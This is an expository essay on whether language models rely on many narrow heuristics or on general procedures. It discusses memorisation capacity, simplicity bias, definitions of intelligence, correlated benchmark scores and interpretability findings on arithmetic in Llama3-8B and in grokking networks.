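The main objection to the rule view is that it could fit any behaviour, since any behaviour can be broken into heuristics if there is no limit on their number. Supporters can reply that they are making a narrower claim, that a model's work on a given input breaks down into rules few enough and clear enough for people to understand.

The reply makes the view testable, but its test is whether people can understand a model's workings, which doesn't distinguish a stock of local rules from a general procedure. Column addition is a general procedure with very few rules, all of them clear, so a model that used it would pass easily. A bag of a billion heuristics might fail, because people could understand each one and still be unable to follow what they did together. Whether people can understand a model's workings does matter a great deal for checking its safety.

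A better reply would specify how much each rule covers, so that interventions could test the claim. For numbers below 100, disabling one of the 500 heuristics should affect at most 100 of the 10,000 possible sums, whereas if the model used column addition, disabling the carry from the ones column should make 4,500 of them wrong. Researchers have found units with narrow roles in models that do arithmetic, but simple local rules are also the easiest to find, so the researchers may have missed a broader mechanism.

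The strongest evidence against the sceptical version would be reliable success on tasks whose parts were all rare, by a measure of rarity fixed in advance. It would also count against this version if models played chmess about as well as chess, with no extra training on the new rules, or if difficulty predicted their failures better than rarity did.

None of this would refute the ambitious version, which expects rules to combine in new ways. It would count against that version if models stopped improving on some kind of task, however many rules they learned, until someone added a different type of mechanism. So would finding that a few mechanisms accounted for most of their performance across unrelated subjects, since the many narrow rules would then explain little of it. Hanson proposed a similar test in 2019, saying that large single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance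 could change his mind.

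## The case that training finds general procedures

Supporters of the algorithm view also start from the fact that training rewards whatever lowers prediction error. They argue that if there is enough training text and it is varied enough, the best way to lower the error is to represent whatever produced the text.

### From prediction to understanding

Suppose a model's training text includes millions of shop receipts. The model can easily learn that the total comes last and is at least as large as any single price. These rules narrow down the total, but the model has to add up the prices to get it exactly.

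Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that to predict the next token well, a model has to understand "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". Because people's thoughts and feelings produce their words, he argued, a good enough predictor could infer how people think, and even estimate what someone wiser than anyone in the data would do. *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”* (2023) quotes a stronger claim by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, that training a model to be really good at predicting the next word is "forcing it to understand". The post replies that a lot of its author's own work in research meetings is glorified autocomplete. If so, useful replies may need less understanding than Hinton supposes.

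Understanding in Hinton's sense also need not involve a short procedure. In a talk that R&D World reported, Hinton said that people understand language much as language models do, using learned features of words rather than symbolic rules. A supporter of the rule view could accept that. In *Does AI Understand the World?*, Andrew Ng concedes that there is no agreed scientific test for understanding, but thinks that language models understand the world to some extent because they build models of it. He cites a network that tracks the board in Othello, and models that were tuned to follow instructions in English but can also follow them in other languages. Rules could explain the second result if they applied to meanings that the languages share, but not if they were tied to English words.

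The argument is strongest for a perfect predictor, but real models are not perfect. If exact totals make up one token in a million, a model that gets them all wrong can still match a perfect predictor on the other 999,999. Training would then do little to replace the model's rough rules with addition.

Sutskever has become less confident about how well models generalise. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview from November 2025, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and then has a less successful career than a gifted student who practises for 100. He was judging the models of the time, and his view is consistent with his earlier argument if models understand only what their data covers thoroughly. But in that case, good prediction does not guarantee general procedures.

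### How much a model can store

A separate argument is that a model has far too little room to memorise its training text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured the capacity of small transformers by training them on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Specifying one token takes 11 bits, or 11 yes-or-no answers, so a sequence contains 704 bits. As the researchers added sequences, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with a million weights could therefore store about 5,100 of these sequences.

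One version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, has 8 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can store 28.8 billion bits. Its vocabulary has about 130,000 tokens, so each token takes 17 bits, and the model has room for 1.7 billion tokens, or one in 9,000 of those in its training text. Ordinary text is partly predictable, so good compression might reduce the 17 bits per token to 4. The model could then store 7.2 billion tokens word for word, about 0.05 per cent of its training text.

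The capacity figure of 3.6 bits per weight is extrapolated from models with at most 20 million weights, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight, and Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured 0.785 in small transformers. At those capacities, the weights could hold between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the training text. Even if training could fill all 32 bits that a computer may use for each weight, they could hold only 0.4 per cent. Web text contains repetition, but each passage would have to occur about 2,000 times on average for the text to fit at 3.6 bits per weight.

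The model must therefore capture the rest in some shorter form, or fail to capture it. Better predictions allow text to be stored in fewer bits. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/8, recording that token with the model's help takes 3 bits instead of 17. A model that saved 10 bits per token on average would save 150 trillion bits over 15 trillion tokens. That is about 5,000 times what its weights can hold, so each stored bit must help in thousands of places on average.

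Morris and colleagues trained models on real text without duplicates and found that the models began to improve on unseen text only once the training set exceeded their capacity. With large enough training sets, the models could complete unseen passages word for word about as often as passages from training, so memorisation no longer explained their successes. The researchers suggest that a model at capacity has to share information between examples. Limited capacity can't be the only cause of generalisation, because Song and Ye found that some small transformers generalised immediately on modular arithmetic even with enough capacity to memorise every training example.

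The calculation rules out a lookup table but not a large stock of rules, which would also compress the text. At 25 weights per rule, 8 billion weights could hold 320 million rules. If each token used only one rule, each rule would have to cover about 47,000 tokens on average, which is easy for a rule like "after 'New', favour 'York'". The calculation supports a general procedure only where the rules would not fit in the weights, as with adding six-digit numbers.

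### Why training might favour short descriptions

Supporters of the algorithm view can also argue that training has a simplicity bias, meaning that among the functions that fit the data, it tends to reach those with short descriptions. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) tested this using networks with seven input bits and one output bit. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2¹²⁸ possible functions. The researchers trained the networks on 64 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 18 billion billion functions fit any such training set perfectly, and choosing among them at random would give chance performance on the test.

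The networks did much better than chance when the target function was simple. To see why, let K be the length in bits of a function's shortest description. The number of functions with length K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, but the probability that a network with random weights computes any one of them falls roughly as 2⁻ᴷ. The two effects cancel, so a random network is about as likely to compute some 20-bit function as some 100-bit function, even though there are about 10²⁴ times as many 100-bit functions.

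This helps because short functions rarely fit by luck. A function unrelated to the target has a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of matching all 64 training labels. There are only about a million 20-bit functions, so almost certainly none matches by accident. There are so many 100-bit functions that about 69 billion do. A 20-bit function that fits has therefore probably captured a real pattern.

Mingard and colleagues also weakened the bias by starting training from larger random weights. The altered networks still fitted their training data perfectly, but they did much worse on new inputs when the target was simple. This is good evidence that the bias causes generalisation in these networks. They found similar patterns in networks that classified handwritten digits and small photographs. They didn't test language models, and they think the success of models like GPT-4 probably also depends on other biases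 from the training method.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that a flexible model generalises well if it has a soft preference for simple solutions. Wilson's example is a curve with terms up to x¹⁵ and a penalty that rises with the power of x. If the data lie on a straight line, the fit uses hardly any of the higher terms, but they remain available for more complicated data. A standard theorem makes the benefit precise. For independent examples and error rates between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

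R ≤ R̂ + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where R is the expected error on new examples of the same kind, R̂ is the error on the n training examples, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the learned function. With a million examples and a 10,000-bit program, we can be 95 per cent confident that the error on new examples is at most 6 percentage points above the training error. For a 100,000-bit program, the margin is 19 points.

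The number of weights does not appear in the theorem's formula. Wilson adds that, after training, larger networks can often be compressed to a smaller size than smaller networks can, though the reason is still an open question. This is evidence against Mitchell's guess that large networks have less need to abstract. But the theorem gives a 10,000-bit set of heuristics the same guarantee as a 10,000-bit procedure, and the guarantee covers only examples of the same kind as the training data.

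### A cheap version of Solomonoff induction

Some researchers compare training to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction from the 1960s. The method takes every program that would output the data so far and combines their predictions of what comes next, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. After 01010101, a program that keeps repeating 01 gets about a million times the weight of a program 20 bits longer that predicts a change. No computer can run the full method, because there are infinitely many programs and some never finish.

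In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry discuss whether ordinary training approximates Solomonoff induction. Lucius suggests that settings of a network's weights act as programs. A simpler function depends on fewer details of the weights, so more settings produce it. If one function fixes 100 yes-or-no choices and another fixes 120, about a million times as many settings produce the first. Training that reaches a setting that fits the data will therefore probably reach a simple function. Lucius calls this story oversimplified.

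Dmitry and Kaarel object that training moves in small steps, so it can find only solutions it can approach gradually. Their example is parity, the odd-or-even task that networks learned for three bits out of 100 in the experiment by Michaud and colleagues. If the answer depends on 20 unknown bits out of 100, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose those bits, and knowing only some of them doesn't help predict the answer. The rule has a short description, and a person could find it from examples with simple algebra, but standard training has almost no signal to follow. Lucius accepts that what training can find matters a great deal, and suggests that people's own rules for what to think about are largely learned heuristics. The comparison between people and training is therefore compatible with some forms of the rule view.

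### When the simplest fit is wrong

A function that is simple for a network may not be simple for us. We can describe y = x² in a few symbols, but Aytekin's small network approximated it with five straight lines, the shape that kind of network produces most easily. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) points out that a bias towards simplicity helps only if the data are simple in a similar sense.

A misleading feature can also be the simplest thing that fits, as location was in the pictures of stars and moons. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that we should distrust simple solutions to problems that have gone unsolved for decades, because they probably rely on superficial features of the training data. It proposes using a very small network to detect shortcuts. If that network does well on a hard task, the dataset probably contains one. Supporters of the algorithm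 view can reply that varied data removes shortcuts. If stars appeared in every position, location would no longer predict the label. This is plausible, but the case for general procedures then depends on which shortcuts the data excludes.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Low error on test data doesn't determine how a model will behave on inputs unlike that data. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on strings like ab, aabb and aaabbb. These strings follow two rules: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and no a comes after a b. They then gave the models prompts that broke the second rule, such as abaa, and checked whether the completions still followed the first, as abaabb does. Such prompts never occur in the training distribution, so how a model completes them doesn't affect its test error.

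Models with ordinary training balanced the letters in 43.7 per cent of cases, while untrained models never did. The researchers also trained some models further on helpful examples and others on misleading ones. All three groups of trained models reached the same minimal test error, but they followed the rule at very different rates. Training produced some extrapolation that the error measure did not reward, which supports the algorithm view a little, but a model could fit the data equally well without extrapolating.

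Few passages of ordinary language are strictly impossible, so real models differ from this example. Reizinger and colleagues therefore also proved that, in an idealised setting, a model can match the training distribution as closely as we like and still fail to learn a new task from examples in its prompt. This is a serious problem for Sutskever's argument, because good average prediction does not guarantee that a model has learned the process behind the data.

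### What would count against the view

Supporters of this view can explain almost any failure by saying that the model was too small or its data not varied enough. To make the view testable, they need to specify in advance which tasks a model should learn a general procedure for, and with how much data. Addition is a good candidate because its procedure is short and examples are plentiful. A model that has learned it should add numbers that were rare in training almost as accurately as common ones. If ever larger models still did worse on the rare numbers, or if extra training examples corrected only similar sums, that would be strong evidence against the view.

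Compressing models is another way to test the view that training finds general procedures. Unlike a set of local rules, a general procedure can cover more cases without getting longer. If the part of a model that researchers had to keep grew in step with the range of cases it could handle, even on tasks with short known procedures, that would count against the view.

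## Accounts of general intelligence as something further

Column addition works for ordinary numbers but not for clock times, where it turns 10:47 plus 38 minutes into 10:85 instead of 11:25. On the general-intelligence view, intelligence is whatever allows a system to notice the error and work out a better method. Supporters of the view disagree about what this further ability is, so a model can count as intelligent by one definition and not by another.

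### Reward in every possible environment

The most general definition comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, and an environment responds to each action with a new observation and a reward. The intelligence of an agent π is

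Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum covers every environment μ in a set E.

- E contains every environment that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in μ.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ.

In Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, each extra bit in an environment's shortest description halves its weight, as in Solomonoff induction. They justify this by arguing that an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations. For example, most people expect 10 after 2, 4, 6, 8, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers and then 58.

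The definition ranks Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, below a very simple learning program. The program keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation. It takes the most rewarding action 90 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise. It ranks higher because it earns some reward in a huge number of environments, while Deep Blue earns a lot of reward at chess and very little anywhere else.

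More foresight brings a higher score. Suppose an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can either rest for a small reward each turn, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one on the next turn. An agent that considers only its next reward will rest forever, even if climbing and sliding would earn over five times as much in two turns.

The score depends only on results, so a bag of heuristics that earned enough reward would count as highly intelligent. The table-keeper is a growing set of conditional rules. Evidence of intelligence in this sense would be success in many environments that the developers had not prepared the system for.

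No one can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes a practical test difficult to build. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity. The weights are open to question because K depends on the programming language, and a difference of only 20 bits between languages can change an environment's weight a millionfold. Most of the work people care about also takes a long program to describe, so it would contribute almost nothing to the score.

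### Turning experience into skill

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that enough built-in knowledge or training data can make a system very good at a task without making it able to learn anything else. No one is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using abilities that also work elsewhere, and we can infer intelligence from their skill in a way that we can't for a program. Chollet concludes that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range.

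Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In outline, each task contributes

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen set of tasks. Value is how much we care about the task. The other new terms all compare amounts of information with the length of the shortest program that performs the task well enough. Priors are the share of that program that the system contains before training. Experience is the useful new information it receives during training. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the program that someone would still have to supply, given the untrained system and the shortest program that handles every training example.

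Suppose two systems each start with a tenth of the solution built in and reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks. The first needs experience equal to another tenth, and the second needs nine tenths. The denominators are 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 and 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0, so the first system, which learns faster, scores five times as high.

The definition also gives less weight to simplicity than Legg and Hutter's does. Chollet imagines a system that learns from two points on a line, −0.75 with the label "false" and 0.15 with the label "true". The shortest rule is "true if above zero", which fails if the next point is −0.1 and its label is "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one labels it correctly. It is just as easy to invent cases where the short rule does better, but the example shows that the simplest account of past data may discard information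 that a system will need later.

Chollet treats the training method as the intelligent system and the finished network as only a fixed skill that the method has produced. Language models blur this distinction because a finished model can learn a new task from instructions or examples in its prompt. Judging how efficiently it learns requires knowing how much of the solution was already in its training text, which outsiders rarely know.

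Chollet's answer was to design unfamiliar tasks. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of grid puzzles that require no language or schooling, only ideas that people may be born with, such as objects, small numbers, basic geometry and the pursuit of goals. Fast learning on such puzzles would be evidence of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a benchmark like this may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

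*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that. By Chollet's definition, a machine that needed 10,000 times as much practice as a person could be less intelligent than the person even if it became better at every existing job. Chollet agrees that skill is the right thing to measure when we only want a system to perform a particular task, but the definition matters more for work no one has foreseen.

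### A profile of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Drawing on a century of research on human mental tests, it assigns 10 points to each of ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed.

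GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. It got 7 points for on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-4 got none. Both scored zero for storing long-term memories. Stronger models have since replaced both, but these scores show how uneven a model's abilities can be.

Of the ten abilities, on-the-spot reasoning is the closest to what proponents of the general-intelligence view have in mind, because it covers new problems that learned habits alone can't solve. A system with none of it could still score 90. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate performance in every ability, so strength in one should not compensate for a severe weakness in another. If the total were the geometric mean of the ten scores, for example, GPT-5's total would be zero because it scored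 zero on at least one ability.

A profile shows where a system is weak, but not whether its scores come from general procedures or from many heuristics.

### General reasoning as a threshold

Some researchers think general intelligence is a procedure that a system either has or lacks. On this threshold view, a mind has a world model and many heuristics, and general reasoning works on top of both. General reasoning lets the mind plan with any new concept before gaining practical experience of it.

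Suppose a person who has forgotten noughts and crosses relearns the rules and has an hour to think before a match. They would probably notice, without playing even an imaginary game, that the centre square lies on four of the eight winning lines. By contrast, an animal that finds a new fruit may have to taste it to learn whether it is good.

Supporters of the threshold view argue that a planning procedure either accepts any concept the mind can construct or works only with the kinds of concept it has already adapted to. They compare this to the difference between a computer that can run any program and a device built for one calculation. They also think the general procedure would be of little use without a rich world model, which would explain why training did not produce it in small, early networks.

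Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 parable "Artificial Addition" illustrates the worry about doing without a general procedure. In it, people can add but don't know how they do it or what addition is. Engineers try to build an adding machine by entering one fact after another, such as that seven plus six is thirteen. When the machine fails on a new sum, some call for more facts and others hope that arithmetic will emerge from learning.

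The parable shows why adding more facts may be the wrong kind of progress. But it depends on general intelligence having a compact procedure, as addition does, and that is the point in dispute. Training can also find a procedure that no one programmed, so the engineers might succeed without knowing the procedure themselves.

Gradualists reply that we have already passed the important thresholds. Ordinary computers have been able to run any program for decades, and researchers have long known of fully general planning methods. One is AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure but has no direct practical use because no computer can run it. Gradualists attribute most of the benefit to accumulated concepts and heuristics. In their view, people outperform other animals because language and culture let them build up far more of these, and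 no extra reasoning procedure is needed to explain the gap.

Supporters of the threshold view answer that language and culture help only a mind that can already plan with concepts it has never tried out. If there is a threshold, a model that crosses it should become able to work out unfamiliar games, sciences and tools at about the same time, whereas gradualists expect models to improve in some areas well before others. But supporters of the threshold view concede that a weak general reasoner would be hard to distinguish from a very good collection of learned skills, so gradual improvement is less damaging to their view than it might seem.

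### Explicit symbols and variables

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, argues in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world* that reliable intelligence needs explicit, persistent internal models of the world that the system keeps up to date. These models depend on variables, which are slots that can hold any value and that the system handles the same way whatever the value. For example, an ant that walks three metres north, four east and one south could head straight home by keeping running totals of its distance north and east, which here end at two and four metres. The same two variables would work for any route.

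Marcus's main example is chess. A conventional chess program stores the position of every piece and updates it after each move. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but then moved its queen over a knight in a game. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, to play illegal moves within a few turns. Marcus concludes that such models imitate familiar openings and fail once the position is unfamiliar, because they have no proper model of the board.

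The illegal moves are good evidence that these models did not track the board reliably, but weaker evidence that reliable tracking requires explicit symbols. Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that a model can fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, just as it can succeed by using a shortcut.

A network might also represent the board as a pattern spread over many units. A probe could read the pattern and an intervention could change it, even if the network had no separate table of pieces. Marcus accepts one such case as solid, a network that tracks the board in Othello. A language model can also write down the position after each move or run a chess program, which gives it explicit variables outside its weights. Marcus regards external tools such as web search as only a partial remedy.

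The requirement is best treated as a hypothesis about what a network needs to track games reliably, rather than as a definition of general intelligence. If a network tracked long and unusual games without error, and researchers found nothing like variables in it, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

### Whether people meet the standard

People fall short of some of these standards too. An amateur who plays chess blindfold may know the rules perfectly but still lose track of a piece and try an illegal move. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer describes the mind as an "adaptive toolbox" of simple heuristics, each suited to certain conditions. For instance, a fielder can catch a high ball by running so that the angle of gaze stays constant, without calculating where the ball will land. Mitchell thinks that people use both world models and heuristics. Chollet doubts that the mind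 is either a collection of special-purpose programs or a blank, all-purpose learner.

So finding heuristics inside a model can't show that it lacks general intelligence, or the same argument would show that people lack it too. How the model behaves when its heuristics fail is more informative. The readers who misremembered who had kicked whom could have reread the sentence and worked it out. A model with general intelligence should have some equivalent way to recover, at least when it has time to reason.

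### What correlated scores show

Another argument for a single general ability is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The research group Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on different benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relationship. Epoch AI also combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

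Ruan and co-authors reported in 2024 that a few underlying dimensions account for most of the differences between models' scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared 19 models on five benchmarks and found that a single factor, a weighted sum of the scores, accounted for 90 per cent of the variation. In human tests, a single factor usually accounts for 40 to 60 per cent.

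Part of the reason is that later models are better at almost everything. After Krakauer removed the trend over time, the average correlation was 0.71 and the single factor still accounted for 77 per cent. That second figure adds little to the first. If n tests all correlate with one another at r, the leading factor accounts for a share of

[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

which for five tests and a correlation of 0.71 is 77 per cent. A large general factor is therefore mostly another way of saying that the scores are correlated, and leaves open why they are.

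Psychologists have argued about this for more than a century. In 1904, Charles Spearman proposed that people's scores on different mental tests are correlated because one general ability contributes to all of them. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice to show that the correlations could have another cause. If you throw 20 dice, leave five of them on the table and throw 16 others, the two totals share five dice. Over many repetitions, the totals correlate at

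5 / √(20 × 21) = 0.24

because the correlation is the number of shared dice divided by the square root of the two numbers of dice multiplied together. Thomson built ten imaginary tests from 145 dice, with no die counting towards more than five tests, and threw them for 36 imaginary pupils. The scores passed Spearman's check for a general factor, although there was none.

In a simpler version, two tests each draw on a random 500 of 1,000 independent elements of ability. They share about half their elements, or 250, so their scores correlate at about 250 / √(500 × 500), or 0.5. With ten such tests, only about one element would appear in all ten, but the leading factor would account for 55 per cent of the variation, which is typical of human tests. *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) describes a simulation with 11 tests and 2,766 independent abilities in which one factor accounted for 48 per cent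 of the variation. The average over a thousand repetitions was 29 per cent.

Tredoux (2025) defends Spearman by arguing that if every element can contribute to any test, the elements are just general ability cut into pieces. This is a fair reply to the version of Thomson's model that draws elements at random, but not to his original dice model, in which no die counted in more than half the tests. Thomson himself called the existence of general ability an open question. According to *Measuring mental capacity*, Spearman's and Thomson's models cannot be distinguished statistically, though they describe the brain very differently.

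In a language model, Thomson's elements could be learned rules. A model trained on more text would have more of them and would do better on most benchmarks, so the rule view predicts correlated scores just as a single general ability does. Thomson concluded that human tests must at least have some elements in common. Language models' scores could correlate even without shared elements, because the common cause may be outside the model. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a "deep" world, where one ability drives every score, and a "contingent" world, where developers pay separately to improve many unrelated abilities, and the scores would look much the same in both.

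Epoch AI found a second, much weaker pattern, on which Anthropic's Claude models ranked highest. These models were strong at tasks that take many steps on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents.

Correlated scores still help to summarise how models compare and predict how a model will do on another benchmark of a familiar type, but they don't provide a natural unit of intelligence. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* notes that modelling assumptions set the intervals on Epoch AI's index, as they do for IQ, so equal steps on the index need not be equal gains in ability.

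To find out why the scores are correlated, researchers would have to improve one skill and see which others improve with it. In the example with 1,000 elements, strengthening 100 of the 500 elements behind one test would also strengthen about 50 of the elements behind any other test. Strengthening a single general ability would raise every score, and if the skills were entirely separate, only the trained one would improve.

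## What has been found inside models that do arithmetic

Researchers have looked inside models as they calculate to find out whether they add by one procedure or by many rules. In the two best-known studies, one team found thousands of simple heuristics in ordinary language models, and another found a compact method based on trigonometry in small networks trained only on addition. Later studies suggest that these findings conflict less than they appear to.

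### A subtraction in Llama3-8B

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four open language models, mainly Llama3-8B. Its running example is "226 − 68 =". Llama3-8B has a single token for each number up to 1,000, and it produces the answer, 158, in one pass, without written reasoning.

To find which components a model uses to solve "226 − 68 =", researchers first ran it on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and recorded its internal activity. They then ran it on "226 − 68 =", replaced one component's output with the recorded output, and measured how far the probability of 158 fell and that of 38 rose. They repeated this for every component and many problems. Only a few attention components mattered. These copy the two numbers and the minus sign to the final position in the text, where later layers compute the answer. A probe could read the answer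 accurately only at that position, and only from about halfway through the model's layers.

To check how complete this circuit was, the researchers replaced all activity outside it with average activity. On a scale where the full model scores 100 per cent and a model with every component averaged scores zero, the circuit scored 96 per cent.

They then looked at single neurons. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5 per cent of the layer, were enough to give correct answers. Over 16 layers, that makes about 3,200 neurons for each of the four operations. Roughly 45 per cent of the important neurons for one operation were unique to it.

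Each of these neurons works much like a conditional rule. A certain pattern activates it, and it then raises the scores of certain answers. One neuron responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to answers that are multiples of 8, or raise the score of 0 when the two numbers are equal. Some respond to only one of the two numbers and seem to prepare information for later layers. For 226 − 68, many neurons each raise the score of 158 slightly, and together they put it ahead of every other number.

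Nikankin and colleagues inspected many neurons, listed types of heuristic, and wrote a program to match neurons to those types. A neuron matched a heuristic if the heuristic should cover at least 60 per cent of the problems that activated the neuron most. The program matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons.

### Disabling the heuristics

If the model relies on narrow rules, disabling one type should mainly affect the problems it covers. Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one type at a time, such as those that respond when the first number is even. Accuracy on the problems that type covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95 per cent, more than on other problems. The model still solved many of them, partly because some neurons miss cases they should cover and partly because other types of heuristic still support the right answer. Switching off the neurons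 most relevant to a particular problem reduced accuracy far more. In Pythia-6.9B, an older open model, disabling 25 per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

With numbers up to 300, Llama3-8B got 96 per cent of subtractions right but only 84 per cent of multiplications. The mistakes did not seem to come from having too few heuristics for a problem. When the researchers compared 50 right answers with 50 wrong ones, the wrong ones had more relevant neurons on average, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. We would expect this from a system that adds up many approximate contributions, though the difference was small.

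*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested three Llama-3 models on the same calculations written as symbols, Python code and word problems, and found a small core of neurons that was important in all three forms. In the 8-billion-weight model, however, only 31 per cent of the shared neurons matched exactly the same types of heuristic in each form. That model got 97 per cent of multiplications right in code, 75 per cent in symbols and 65 per cent in words.

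The researchers then took problems that the model had solved when they were written as code or words but failed when they were written as symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97 per cent of the failed additions and subtractions and at least 80 per cent of the failed multiplications. The model therefore already had neurons that could deliver the right answer. The experiment doesn't show what went wrong earlier, because the copied activity came from late layers and may already contain the answer.

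### Memorising first, then generalising

Networks trained only on arithmetic can learn a much tidier method. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. A clock face uses addition modulo 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers modulo 113.

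The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest, as a lookup table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose abruptly to almost 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

The network had learned to place numbers on circles and add them by rotation. On a clock face each hour takes up 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Together they make 390°, which is a full turn plus 30°, the position of 1. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine and combines them with two standard identities:

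cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 10, the cosine is 0.5 and the sine is −0.87. For 3, they are 0 and 1. The identities give 0.87 and 0.5, the cosine and sine of 30°.

To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate a score equal to the cosine of the angle between it and the result. The right answer, 1 o'clock, gets a score of 1, but its neighbours, 12 and 2 o'clock, get 0.87, so a little noise could change the choice. Adding scores from a second circle with a different step size widens the gap. If each hour takes up 150° on the second circle, 1 o'clock still gets a score of 1 there, but 12 and 2 o'clock get −0.87. The total is then 2 for the right answer and at most 1 for every other hour. The network for 113 used five circles.

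Interventions supported this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies, one for each circle, from the network's output made its error much larger, while keeping only those five reduced the error by 70 per cent. Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency, and replacing their activity with the formula's values did not change the accuracy.

Using the same kind of intervention during training, Nanda and colleagues found that gradual changes inside the network preceded the jump. The network memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, it gradually built the rotation method, with no visible improvement on unseen pairs. It then lost its memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. Weight decay, a part of training that steadily shrinks the weights, appears to cause this shift, because the rotation method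 solves the task with smaller weights than memorising does. The networks never made the jump without weight decay or a similar constraint. When there were enough training pairs, accuracy on unseen pairs improved without the delay.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also attributes the process to two circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same delayed jump and the same identities in a network that generates images of the answers.

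Language models may not go through anything similar when they learn ordinary arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia-6.9B at intervals from step 23,000 of training to the end, at step 143,000. Its heuristics accumulated gradually and already explained most of its arithmetic at the first of these checkpoints, so there was no sign of one method replacing another.

### A reliable method with unreliable parts

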